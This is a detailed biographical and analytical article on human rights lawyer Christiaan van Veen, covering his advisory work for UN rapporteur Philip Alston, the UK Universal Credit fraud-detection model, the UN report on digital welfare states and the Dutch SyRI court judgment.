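# Christiaan van Veen: human rights lawyer and founder of NYU's Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project

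## Legal education, commercial practice and the move to the United Nations

Christiaan van Veen is a Dutch human rights lawyer who has worked mainly on the effects of digital government on poor people and, more recently, on climate change. In 2014, after five years at a commercial law firm in Amsterdam, he began advising Philip Alston, an Australian law professor at New York University (NYU) who had just become UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. A UN Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on one subject. Van Veen advised Alston until 2020. He founded the Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project at NYU School of Law in 2019 and directed it until 2022. Since 2023 he has worked on climate change, biodiversity loss and pollution, including as an attorney in the case that Milieudefensie,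 the Dutch arm of Friends of the Earth, brought against Shell.

These dates come from the biography in Maastricht University's *Theo van Boven Lecture 2025* (2025), written for a lecture on 16 April 2025 (Ars Aequi, *Theo van Boven Lecture 2025*, 2025). Several older biographies still online are partly out of date, so the 2025 biography is the better guide where they differ. Melbourne Law School's *Christiaan van Veen*, which has a heading for his teaching in 2023, and OpenGlobalRights' undated author note, *Christiaan van Veen*, still present him as director of the NYU project, but Maastricht University's *Past events* lists him as its "former Director".

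A digital welfare state is a system of social benefits that governments increasingly run with digital data and automated tools, from identity checks to fraud detection. Alston (2019), in *Statement by Philip Alston*, told a committee of the UN General Assembly that governments use such tools to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Lawyers distinguish economic and social rights, such as the rights to social security, health, housing and education, from civil and political rights such as privacy. Alston also complained that studies of technology and human rights dealt overwhelmingly with privacy, free expression, fair trials and discrimination, and that only a handful covered the full range of threats from the digital welfare state. Much of van Veen's work since then has addressed this gap in the research.

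Some of it has also gone through the courts. Alston submitted an amicus brief (a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in the Dutch litigation over SyRI, a government tool that pooled official data to flag people as likely to commit fraud. In the title of his Maastricht lecture, Van Veen asked whether strategic human rights litigation, which aims to change law or policy beyond the interests of the parties, can "save the world".

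### Education, early practice and teaching

Van Veen studied European and international law at master's level at Utrecht University, where he graduated cum laude, and at NYU. According to Maastricht University, he worked in 2007 and 2008 for the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and for the European Commission, the EU's executive, on litigation before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

He then practised telecoms, media and antitrust law as an attorney in Amsterdam from 2008 to 2013. His biographies don't name the firm, but Maastricht University calls it "leading" and Melbourne Law School calls it "top-tier". Neither connects this regulatory work with poverty or social security, so joining Alston was a change of field.

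Two shorter engagements, which the 2025 biography does not date, brought him closer to international institutions. One was an NYU International Finance and Development Fellowship in the World Bank's legal department, the Legal Vice Presidency. The fellowship was probably less grand than its title suggests. NYU Law's *International Finance and Development Fellows* describes the fellowships as post-graduation placements of at least ten weeks, with modest financial support, awarded competitively to full-time students on the school's LLM, a master's degree in law. The other engagement was a consultancy for the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's human rights secretariat, which also supplies Special Rapporteurs with staff.

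Van Veen has also taught graduate courses as an Adjunct Professor at NYU School of Law and as a Senior Fellow in the master's programme at Melbourne Law School.

### How a Special Rapporteur's mandate works

The UN began appointing independent human rights experts in 1967, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Independent Human Rights Experts*. The UN calls the system "special procedures", and each expert has a mandate covering either a theme or a country. Northeastern University School of Law's *Special procedures* lists 46 thematic and 13 country mandates as of October 2022. The experts serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries, for up to six years.

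Five ambassadors, one from each of the UN's regional groups, interview shortlisted candidates for special rapporteur by telephone and make recommendations in a public report. The president of the Human Rights Council then proposes a candidate, and the Council approves the choice (Samoa Ombudsman, 2022). Baudelaire Ndong Ella, then the Council's president, appointed Alston on 7 May 2014, according to NYU Law's *Philip Alston appointed Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2014). Alston had previously served as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2004 to 2010.

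According to *Role of the Special Rapporteur*, by the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, each year the officeholder makes official visits to two countries and writes two thematic reports, one for the Human Rights Council in June and one for the General Assembly in October. The Special Rapporteur also writes to governments about urgent or especially important problems, often based on information from civil society groups.

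Alston served from June 2014 to April 2020. *UN Special Rapporteur on Extreme Poverty and Human Rights*, a page by NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which he co-chaired, gives his output as 11 official country visits and 12 thematic reports, almost exactly what would be expected from six years of the routine. Two partial lists of the countries, in University Network for Human Rights' *Philip Alston* and Limon's *Inequality, discrimination and social rights in the 'Anglosphere'*, together name eleven: Chile, China, Ghana, Laos, Malaysia, Mauritania, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

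A Special Rapporteur cannot give a government orders or officially enter a country without an invitation. Alston told the development news outlet Devex in early 2018 that about half of the countries he wanted to visit invited him, while others kept replying that they were busy or did not reply. He could, however, write to any government about a sufficiently serious allegation. In Devex's *Human rights and poverty expert Philip Alston walks a fine line*, he also described his relationship with the UN, which paid for the work and provided facilities but did not review his reports before publication. He was not a UN official, though headlines called him one. Alston thought the distance useful to both sides, because he could say things that UN staff agreed with but could not say, and they could disown him when he caused trouble. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, once did so over a short report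 on Sri Lanka.

That leaves persuasion and publicity, which have a mixed record. The best evidence that they can work comes from Haiti, where the target was the UN itself. Infected UN peacekeepers brought cholera to the country in 2010, and the outbreak affected more than 800,000 people and killed an estimated 10,000. The UN denied legal responsibility for about six years. Alston pressed officials in private for eight or nine months before his report came out in 2016, when he called the denial "a disgrace". Soon afterwards Ban apologised for the first time and the UN announced a trust fund. Devex noted, though, that by early 2018 the fund appeared to be far short of its $400 million goal.

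A smaller example dates from Alston's first months in the post. He and two other UN rapporteurs condemned the city of Detroit for cutting off water to people who could not pay, and within days the authorities announced that they would revise policies they had called non-negotiable. This account comes from *Basic Needs, Basic Rights*, an article published by Alston's employer, NYU Law, and it does not show that the criticism caused the change. Alston was not optimistic about his influence in the United States. He told Devex that in most countries a finding by a UN expert makes news and the government wants to respond. The United States, in his words, "does not care about the United Nations", and it has so many campaigning groups that someone has usually reported a scandal before a rapporteur arrives.

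### Van Veen's part in the mandate

Alston did this work on top of a full teaching load and made many of the country visits during academic breaks, so others did much of the preparation. He told Devex that three staff in New York, an assistant in Geneva and some NYU research assistants helped to prepare an internal study of about 200 to 300 pages before a country visit. The public report is far shorter because the UN imposes a strict word limit, so much of what an adviser on such a team produces is probably never published.

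Officials from the UN human rights office support Special Rapporteurs, and those rapporteurs who are academics may also draw on their universities, as Northeastern University School of Law explains. Van Veen worked on the university side. He was close to the mandate for six years, but he was not a UN official or the author of its reports, which were published under Alston's name. The arrangement continued under Alston's successor, Olivier De Schutter. During his tenure, the *Team* page of the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights listed a "Senior Advisor" among the external advisers, separately from the UN office's support.

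Alston paid the fullest public tribute to van Veen's role on 18 October 2019, when he presented his last report to the General Assembly in person. He thanked "first and foremost" van Veen, "my trusted adviser from the beginning", and then three other NYU colleagues, Rebecca Riddell, Bassam Khawaja and Anna Bulman. This is strong evidence that van Veen mattered to the work, but he stands out partly because Alston could name him. Alston had just said that UN custom prevented him from naming the officials who had helped him. He said he owed "a huge debt" to one of them, who had worked with him for almost the whole six years, and that she deserved great credit for whatever the mandate had achieved.

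Van Veen's contribution to a particular inquiry before 2018 is clearest for the visit to the United States from 1 to 15 December 2017. In the first footnote of the resulting *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2018) thanked van Veen, Bulman, Ria Singh Sawhney and staff of the UN human rights office for their "superb research and analysis". There is less evidence of his contribution to the earlier visits to Chile, Romania, Mauritania, China and Saudi Arabia, which Alston's words "from the beginning" include but do not name.

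Alston deliberately chose a rich country. When he took the post, he had argued that a rapporteur should judge states by their resources, and that the United States could lift all of its poor out of poverty with suitable policies. He received more than 40 detailed written submissions before visiting California, Alabama, Georgia, Puerto Rico, West Virginia and Washington, D.C. He reported that about 40 million Americans lived in poverty, 18.5 million of them in extreme poverty, and concluded that the persistence of extreme poverty in such a wealthy country is "a political choice made by those in power".

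American governments have long refused to treat economic and social rights as full human rights, and the United States has not accepted at home the obligations that most other states have agreed to in this area. Alston maintained that refusing to recognise an obligation does not remove it, but he based most of the report on civil and political rights, which the country has accepted. He described, for instance, how identification rules, relocated polling stations and unpaid court fines keep poor people from voting. This fit a view he had already expressed to NYU Law in 2014, that people who struggle every day to survive often have no time, transport or energy to vote, so the right to vote is worth little to them without economic rights.

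One paragraph of the report touches on the subject van Veen later specialised in. Alston wrote that some commentators expected artificial intelligence and other new technologies to help reduce poverty and others worried about lost jobs, but that "remarkably little attention" had gone to how these technologies were already affecting poor Americans. He added that the poor are often a testing ground for practices that governments later apply to everyone. He cited experience in support of this but gave no example in the paragraph. The footnote credits people for the research without specifying what each did, so the passage does not show that van Veen held these views or drafted it.

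His job title also shifted toward technology. According to Melbourne Law School, he was first senior adviser and then special adviser on new technologies, though it does not date the change. The Maastricht biography gives only "senior advisor" for the whole period from 2014 to 2020, but this looks like an abridgement, since nothing in it contradicts the second title. By the time of Alston's speech in October 2019, technology had grown from a paragraph into the subject of an entire thematic report. Van Veen was already directing the NYU project, with six months of the mandate left. Alston had also visited the United Kingdom in November 2018, between the American visit and that report. Limon, who heads the Universal Rights Group, a think tank, thinks the American and British visits in many ways defined Alston's six years.

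## Universal Credit and the UN report on digital welfare states

Six months before he went to the United Kingdom with Alston, van Veen wrote an essay on human rights and artificial intelligence (AI) with Corinne Cath, then at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The occasion was a workshop at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Van Veen and Cath (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that human rights are a firmer basis for governing AI than the ethics principles technology companies were then writing for themselves.

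### Human rights and corporate ethics

Van Veen and Cath thought AI was likely to redistribute power and might do the most harm to the people who had the least of it. Human rights give these people, and the organisations that represent them, a language and a set of procedures for contesting what states and companies do. Microsoft had promised in early 2018 to follow six ethical principles, including fairness and inclusiveness, and proposed that a committee of its own senior officials monitor them. Van Veen and Cath asked who would decide that a company had violated such a principle, and what would happen next. Courts and UN bodies, by contrast, have spent decades working out what counts as a human rights violation and what remedy should follow. Human rights are also universal, which suits a technology that crosses borders. Domestic law lacks that reach, and ethical standards are more open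 to the objection that values differ between cultures.

The essay lists doubts that people working in AI were likely to raise: that criminal law and safety rules may be enough, that human rights norms are too vague for a technical field, and that courts are too slow and might stifle innovation.

On vagueness, Van Veen and Cath replied that rights have a clearer meaning than ethical principles because courts have interpreted them. That argument works against Microsoft's list, but the right to social security, like the list, gives little guidance to an engineer who must choose a tolerable error rate for a benefit system. Van Veen and Cath deliberately left concrete cases aside, so they did not show how a court would supply that guidance.

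On speed, they replied that human rights bodies can often respond at short notice. Some can, but Special Rapporteurs cannot give orders, and courts, which can, often take years. Even a quick court order may not achieve much. In April 2019 Kenya's High Court temporarily stopped the government from making its new digital ID compulsory for public services. Van Veen reported in *Why the Digitization of Welfare States is a Pressing Human Rights Issue* (2019) that the government had still registered an overwhelming majority of the population, many of them probably afraid of losing services.

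Van Veen and Cath accepted that countries also need legislation and ethical guidelines, and called human rights an additional safeguard, most useful where domestic remedies are missing. This position is hard to fault, but it leaves open how much human rights add in a country that has such remedies.

Universal reach is the weakest of the claimed advantages. For most economic and social rights, it does not extend to the United States, where Microsoft and IBM are based. Human rights treaties also bind states rather than companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the essay faults companies for ignoring, are not binding law, so a company can ignore them at little legal risk until a government legislates.

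Van Veen and Cath acknowledged that UN human rights bodies had paid the subject little sustained attention, with a few exceptions such as Alston's work on poor Americans. Until that changed, they wrote, the criticism that the human rights regime gave little guidance on AI was "a valid one". They also wanted campaigners to look beyond privacy and free expression to rights such as health, education and work.

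### Universal Credit and the visit of November 2018

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are unemployed or on low incomes. The government made it "digital by default", meaning that people normally claim online and then deal with officials through an online account that includes a journal. Van Veen remembered that when he and Alston raised this during their visit to Britain, many of the people they met gave them "puzzled looks", wondering why a UN poverty expert was asking about websites.

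Alston said in his closing statement on 16 November that the postwar welfare state was gradually disappearing "behind a webpage and an algorithm" (quoted in Dencik, 2021, *The Datafied Welfare State*). Human Rights Watch, which published its own findings on British poverty in the same month as Alston's final report, also linked the shift to digital services with the government's efforts to cut welfare spending.

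*Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), the report to the General Assembly that followed the visit, cites a Lloyds Bank survey in which 11.9 million people, 22 per cent of the population, lacked the digital skills needed for day-to-day life. Another 4.1 million adults stayed offline because they thought the internet insecure, and almost half of them came from low-income households. Alston also wrote that "an additional 19 per cent" could not do things like turn on a device or open an app. This looks like a slip, because anyone who can't turn on a device presumably also lacks everyday digital skills. The two groups therefore probably overlap and don't add up to 41 per cent.

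Claimants can also face difficulties once they are online. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, told Alston that the online portal could confuse claimants and obscure legal decisions, making those decisions harder to understand and appeal. It also alleged that the portal gave claimants unlawful information. Charities of this kind mostly see the cases that go wrong, so their evidence is better at showing that a problem exists than how common it is. Alston did not want to abolish the technology, which he conceded had "huge potential" and could greatly improve the lives of poorer people if governments changed their policies.

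In September 2019, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly about round-the-clock surveillance, decisions by algorithm and the difficulty of appealing against a computer. Alston observed that these comments applied to his own government's Universal Credit system.

The clearest evidence of Van Veen's own part in the British work is an article he wrote with Alston for the Guardian on 27 June 2019, *How Britain's welfare state has been taken over by shadowy tech consultants*. Alston later cited it in the General Assembly report to support the statement that digital welfare states are emerging in many countries. Later evidence only partly supports the headline. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the public sector depends on a few large technology suppliers and that the government seems "worryingly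 comfortable" with this. But the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, lists no third-party involvement in its main fraud-detection algorithm.

A cyber incident in late 2026 added to the worry about relying on a webpage. On 27 November DWP (2026) announced that it had taken online services down after the incident. The UK's 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their journals, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Most importantly, payments continued. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* records that accounts returned on 2 December, though Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported a warning that access might be intermittent at first.

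### The department's reply and its fraud model

The algorithm that has since drawn most criticism did not exist when Alston visited. DWP began using machine learning on Universal Credit advances in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's account of a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. An advance is money that a new claimant can request before the first regular payment. The model, trained on past claims, estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Staff review the high-risk requests and approve or decline them.

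DWP defended this system in a July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which puts the model at about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. Reviewers see a mixture of high-risk and control cases and do not know which ones the model picked. When they approve a high-risk request, the median delay is one day. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model. The alternative also has drawbacks, since DWP previously required every claimant to attend an interview before it paid an advance, according to a December 2025 transparency record with the same title.

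The assessment compares groups using two ratios. The first is the rate at which the model refers a group's requests to staff, divided by the rate for a comparison group. The second is the share of a group's referred requests that staff then decline, divided by the same share for the comparison group. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff decline the request.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
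|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

These ratios support a further conclusion that DWP did not draw. Let *r* be the first ratio, *c* the second, and *p* the share of the comparison group's referrals that are correct. Requests that the model refers and staff then approve are *r*(1 − *cp*)/(1 − *p*) times as common in the group as in the comparison group, which is at least *r* if *c* is no greater than 1. So people aged 55 to 65 with legitimate requests face the extra check at least 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, measured as a share of all requests from each age group. For non-UK nationals, the figure is about 2.3 or more.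 DWP did not publish *p*, but if it were one half, the figure for the older group would be about 4.

Having both ratios below 1 is a weak test of fairness, so DWP was too generous in treating the results for couples as a "good" outcome on that basis. Referrals of couples are correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, and by the same formula the model wrongly refers couples more often than single people whenever *p* exceeds roughly a fifth.

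The analysis also has large gaps. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's equality questions. The analysis has no results for race or sex, and its "reported an illness" category differs from the legal definition of disability. The one-day delay figure covers only people whose advances staff approved, so it cannot show how many honest claimants staff refused.

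Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. In the transparency record, DWP withheld the model's architecture, its datasets and how often the department uses it, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but the official who made the decision doesn't know whether the model was involved, so it is hard to see how the claimant would find out. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people profiled at around a million a year and reports that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official, told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, The Stack reported. Publishing the exact signals the model uses does carry that risk, but the risk is a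 poor reason to withhold how often the department uses the model.

Outsiders still struggle to find out how the model treats different groups. When the IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK after Brexit, investigated whether the model uses nationality as a risk factor, DWP agreed to discuss the data, but the watchdog could not publish the details because they were classified. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the figures. The statement may be true, since the advances model sends requests to a member of staff first, but it does not explain how the model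 affects different groups.

DWP's use of AI is spreading. In July 2025 the advances model was the only machine learning model the department ran at scale. By November 2026 it was testing another to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, again with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are receiving the right amount, and can uncover underpayments as well as fraud. DWP also uses AI for purposes other than checking claimants. In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* found "indications of positive impact" on service and productivity from the department's experiments, which included using AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing.

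Britain is a fair test of the 2018 essay, with mixed results. Alston and van Veen raised the subject early, but much of the public evidence of bias came through domestic law and MPs. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an earlier internal analysis under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department then promised to publish its bias analyses, according to the Public Law Project.

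### The report to the General Assembly

In his October 2019 report (A/74/493), Alston widened the inquiry from Britain to the world. He states in the first footnote that he prepared it "in close collaboration with" van Veen. This is a stronger credit than in the American report, which thanked van Veen along with others, but it does not show who wrote what, and the text is Alston's.

He drew on his visits to the United States and the United Kingdom, meetings with experts in Berlin and at Princeton, and some 60 submissions from 34 countries, including 22 governments. Contributors were self-selected, and many were campaigners. Such a collection is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

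Alston sorted the material into six uses of technology. Governments use it to verify identity, as India does with its biometric Aadhaar system, and to decide who is eligible. They also use it to calculate and pay benefits, which in Australia included the "robo-debt" scheme that sent vast numbers of debt notices with very high error rates. The fourth use is fraud detection, as with the Dutch SyRI system. The fifth is scoring risks and needs. Austria uses an algorithm to determine how much help unemployed people get, while a Polish court struck down a similar scheme. The sixth is communication with claimants. Sweden had to withdraw an automated system for jobseekers in 2018 after it probably got as many as 15 per cent of its decisions wrong.

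His most instructive case on eligibility is the Canadian province of Ontario, which automated these decisions in 2014 with software based on Cúram, an off-the-shelf IBM package. A year later the provincial auditor reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. By then the system had cost 290 million. Caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to make sure claimants were treated fairly, and they found the system's decisions very hard to understand. The errors average roughly 124,000 dollars a case, far more than one household's benefits, so a "case" is probably a fault that affected many people. The report gives the 140 million only as the sum involved in errors, so it may not all have been lost. Ontario's problems came from conventional software rather than advanced AI.

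Why had governments not regulated the companies that build such systems? Alston blamed four arguments that the industry and its political allies make, and answered each:

- **Innovation needs freedom from regulation.** He replied that this leaves a handful of executives to decide where society goes. That is a serious objection, but it concerns who should decide, and doesn't settle whether regulation slows innovation.
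- **There are no universal values.** Governments have already accepted human rights standards, many of them binding, and courts have applied them for decades. This is his best answer, although agreement on a right still leaves room for dispute about what a particular system must do.
- **Governments are too slow and clumsy.** Finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals could say the same, yet governments regulate them. Alston added that there was no empirical evidence of a fundamental conflict between innovation and regulation, but he cited no research for so broad a statement.
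- **The free market is the best regulator.** He pointed to the industry's lack of competition and its recent scandals.

He then dismissed the industry's ethics codes as open-ended, unaccountable and only nominally connected to human rights law. Van Veen and Cath had made much the same argument seventeen months earlier. The overlap suggests that Van Veen may have drafted the passage, but does not prove it.

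Alston mainly recommended that governments legally require technology companies to respect human rights, which amounts to conceding the weakness in the essay's claim about universal reach. He also wanted every digital benefit system to keep a genuine non-digital option, provide training and access to equipment, and involve its intended users in the design. He asked governments to stop "obsessing about fraud" and cost savings and to start with how technology could raise poor people's standard of living. He gave little detail on what such a system would look like and said much more about what governments should avoid.

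### Reception

Alston expected critics to call the report one-sided. He defended it by saying that the digital welfare state had plenty of cheerleaders and too few people urging caution. This justifies a critical report, but the report doesn't help a minister weigh the harms against the benefits, because it never tries to measure the benefits.

Human Rights Watch (2019) announced that seven human rights groups had urged governments to heed Alston's warnings. The published doubts were mostly about the report's effectiveness. In *UN special rapporteur on digital technology and social protection*, Kayser-Bril thought the report might have little impact on welfare policy in the short run. He wrote for AlgorithmWatch, which had sent Alston a submission, so he was a sympathetic reader. Ronny Patz, a UN specialist at the University of Munich, told him that rapporteurs address public opinion much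 more than diplomats and that it was unclear whether this influences governments.

Alston more or less agreed. The report warns of humankind "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia", and he told a forum at his university that he needed such lines to get media attention. NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia* also quotes him as saying that simply speaking the truth loudly to governments has "very limited traction".

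In a December 2019 post on the report, Van Veen wrote that he hoped it would convince human rights, digital rights and welfare rights groups that digitisation threatened a range of rights and that this called for "a more forceful response". By then, some Dutch groups had taken their government to court over SyRI.

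## The court case against the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI

The Dutch groups wanted to stop the government from using System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. Officials had run pilot versions for nearly ten years before parliament gave the system a legal basis in 2014. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, no politician voted against it, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had raised significant objections.

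### How SyRI worked

The Hague District Court (2020) pieced the procedure together from the legislation and from what the State was willing to explain:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, agreed on a project and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for it. They had to state their aim, the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted. Each body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary.
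2. A national steering group, made up of bodies that fight fraud, advised the minister. If the request met the conditions, the minister approved it and announced the project in the Government Gazette.
3. The bodies handed over data from a list of 17 categories. These included work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and fines, as well as whether someone had health insurance.
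4. A private foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, pooled the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. This is pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation, because the foundation kept a key that could reverse it.
5. The foundation ran the coded files through the risk model. Each risk indicator carried points, with more for rarer ones, and a score that reached a preset cut-off produced a "potential hit". The foundation then decoded the hits and sent them to the ministry.
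6. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate weeded out false hits and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent risk reports on these people or companies to the participating bodies and kept them in a register for up to two years. Police and prosecutors could ask for them too.

Officials did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or even flagged them. Anyone could ask to see their own entry in the register, but only someone who already suspected something would think to. The State also kept the indicators and the model secret, apart from a few examples, such as a bank balance that grows very fast in one year.

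The government launched five SyRI projects after the law took effect, all in what it called problem areas. According to Privacy First, a campaign group that was one of the claimants, the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed in June 2019 that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster since its introduction.

### The claimants and the UN brief

The coalition sued in March 2018. Privacy First lists the coalition's members as the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Civil Rights Platform, Privacy First itself, a foundation defending the privacy of psychotherapy patients, and the National Clients' Council, which speaks for benefit recipients. Two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, joined as individuals, and the trade union FNV joined later that year. The lawyers Anton Ekker and Douwe Linders represented them.

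The NYU project, which van Veen then directed, worked with Alston on an amicus brief that Alston submitted in October 2019. The brief was Alston's, as the UN reports were, and in describing the collaboration, van Veen does not specify who wrote which part. He went to The Hague for the hearing later that October, but he was not counsel for the claimants.

The most detailed published summary of the brief is in *The Dutch SyRI Case* by Ingrid Leijten, a constitutional lawyer at Leiden University. According to Leijten, Alston discussed privacy but also argued from the right to social security in Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The UN committee that monitors this treaty allows states to withdraw or reduce benefits only on reasonable grounds, under national law and with due process. SyRI was hard to reconcile with these conditions, because a claimant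 could not know how the algorithm had turned a mass of personal data into a risk score that might lead to a sanction. Alston also placed SyRI in a political context in which governments had been cutting welfare spending and emphasizing fraud, and were now aiming digital tools at the people least able to defend their social rights.

His other main argument was about where the State used SyRI, which he wrote "appears to be directly targeted at poorer groups" (quoted in DutchNews.nl, 2019). The brief contrasted this with Dutch systems for detecting tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes, which had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. The comparison is effective because the same state had used much the same technique to look for fraud by a different group of people.

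Alston added that, since only a small percentage of welfare recipients commit fraud, they have a right not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the rarity of fraud also helps the State's case. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 commit fraud, and that a model flags 16 of them along with a tenth of the honest people. It then flags 114 people, 98 of them honest, which supports Alston's argument. But inspectors would find one fraudster for every seven people they checked, compared with one in 50 if they picked people at random. The State published nothing to show whether SyRI was anywhere near that accurate.

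### The hearing of 29 October 2019

Van Veen described the hearing three days later in *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State*, published by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. His project had just helped write a brief against the system, but he set out the State's position at some length. The three judges began by asking what SyRI was, because the two sides had described it in radically different ways.

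The State argued that SyRI only compared existing government files to find simple inconsistencies, and that its algorithm used predefined indicators and did not learn. It said a risk report was at most a starting point for an investigation and could not by itself lead to a fine or stop a benefit. The State also saw no harm to people whom SyRI did not flag, since the foundation had pseudonymised their data and later removed it.

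The claimants described SyRI as a large-scale profiling operation aimed at entire poor neighbourhoods. The authorities had not collected the data for enforcement, and by combining so many categories of it they could build a very intimate picture of a person. The claimants also pointed out that neither they nor the court could check the State's description of the system because its key parts were secret.

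When asked why the State could not be more open, its lawyer warned that claimants would game the system. She mentioned an earlier pilot that had used water consumption to find people who falsely claimed to live alone, and said people might leave their taps running if they knew water use was an indicator. Some of the audience snickered. The worry had some basis, because very low water use can suggest that nobody really lives at an address, and a running tap would hide this. But the pilot was already public knowledge, so it was a poor example of something that had to stay secret.

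The judges also asked how officials chose the neighbourhoods. The State replied that requests to use SyRI were usually based on "the law, experience and logical thinking". The court noted that many people in Bloemendaal, one of the richest municipalities in the country, enjoy classical concerts, just as many people in a problem neighbourhood receive benefits, and asked why the second fact justified using SyRI. The State's lawyer admitted that officials usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in the chosen areas and treated a higher proportion of residents on benefits as sufficient reason.

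This was probably the most damaging admission of the day. The choice has some logic, because if fraud rates are the same everywhere, an area with more claimants will still contain more benefit fraud. But parliament had also authorised SyRI for tax and labour fraud, and the number of people on benefits doesn't show where those occur.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must meet a "pressing social need" and strike a fair balance between its purpose and the loss of privacy.

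The court accepted the State's purpose for SyRI. It agreed that the welfare system depends on keeping out people who are not entitled to it, and that the government should use new technology for this. It noted uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced nothing, but the court held that the State did not have to prove the system's effectiveness in advance.

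The State lost on the fair balance test, mainly because of secrecy. The judges could not check its description of SyRI because it had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, nor anything else they could verify. They assumed in the State's favour that SyRI did not currently use deep learning or data mining, but noted that the law would have allowed both. They also did not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report they knew nothing about. Such a report had no direct legal effect, but the court thought it significantly affected a person's private life.

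SyRI had other defects besides its secrecy. It was "hard to imagine" any personal data that the system could not process, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined. The steering group could not fill this role because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in fighting fraud.

The court did not require the State to publish everything, however. It required insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least" further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of insight. A future government could therefore try to keep a model secret from the public and let an independent body inspect it. The judges also refused to order the State to disclose the risk models it had already used.

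The court gave the amicus brief limited weight in its three paragraphs on discrimination. In paragraph 6.91 the judges warned that risk models can have discriminatory effects, relying on the Council of State and a letter from a Dutch minister. In 6.92 they recorded the claimants' argument that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods, and noted that the union and the UN Special Rapporteur supported it. In 6.93 they gave their own view that using SyRI only in problem areas was not necessarily disproportionate, but risked inadvertently making connections based on bias, such as a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but objected that nobody could check whether it had.

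The court ruled that the part of the law governing SyRI had no binding effect. It left in place the more general provision that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud.

### Van Veen's reading and the scholars' doubts

In an essay for OpenGlobalRights soon after the judgment, van Veen called it a clear victory for the claimants and above all for the residents of the targeted neighbourhoods. He rightly thought that the lack of transparency had mattered especially to the judges. He also suggested that they might have reviewed the law so thoroughly because parliament had passed it without meaningful debate. That is possible, but the judges did not give this as a reason, and they acknowledged that the legislature had considered Article 8.

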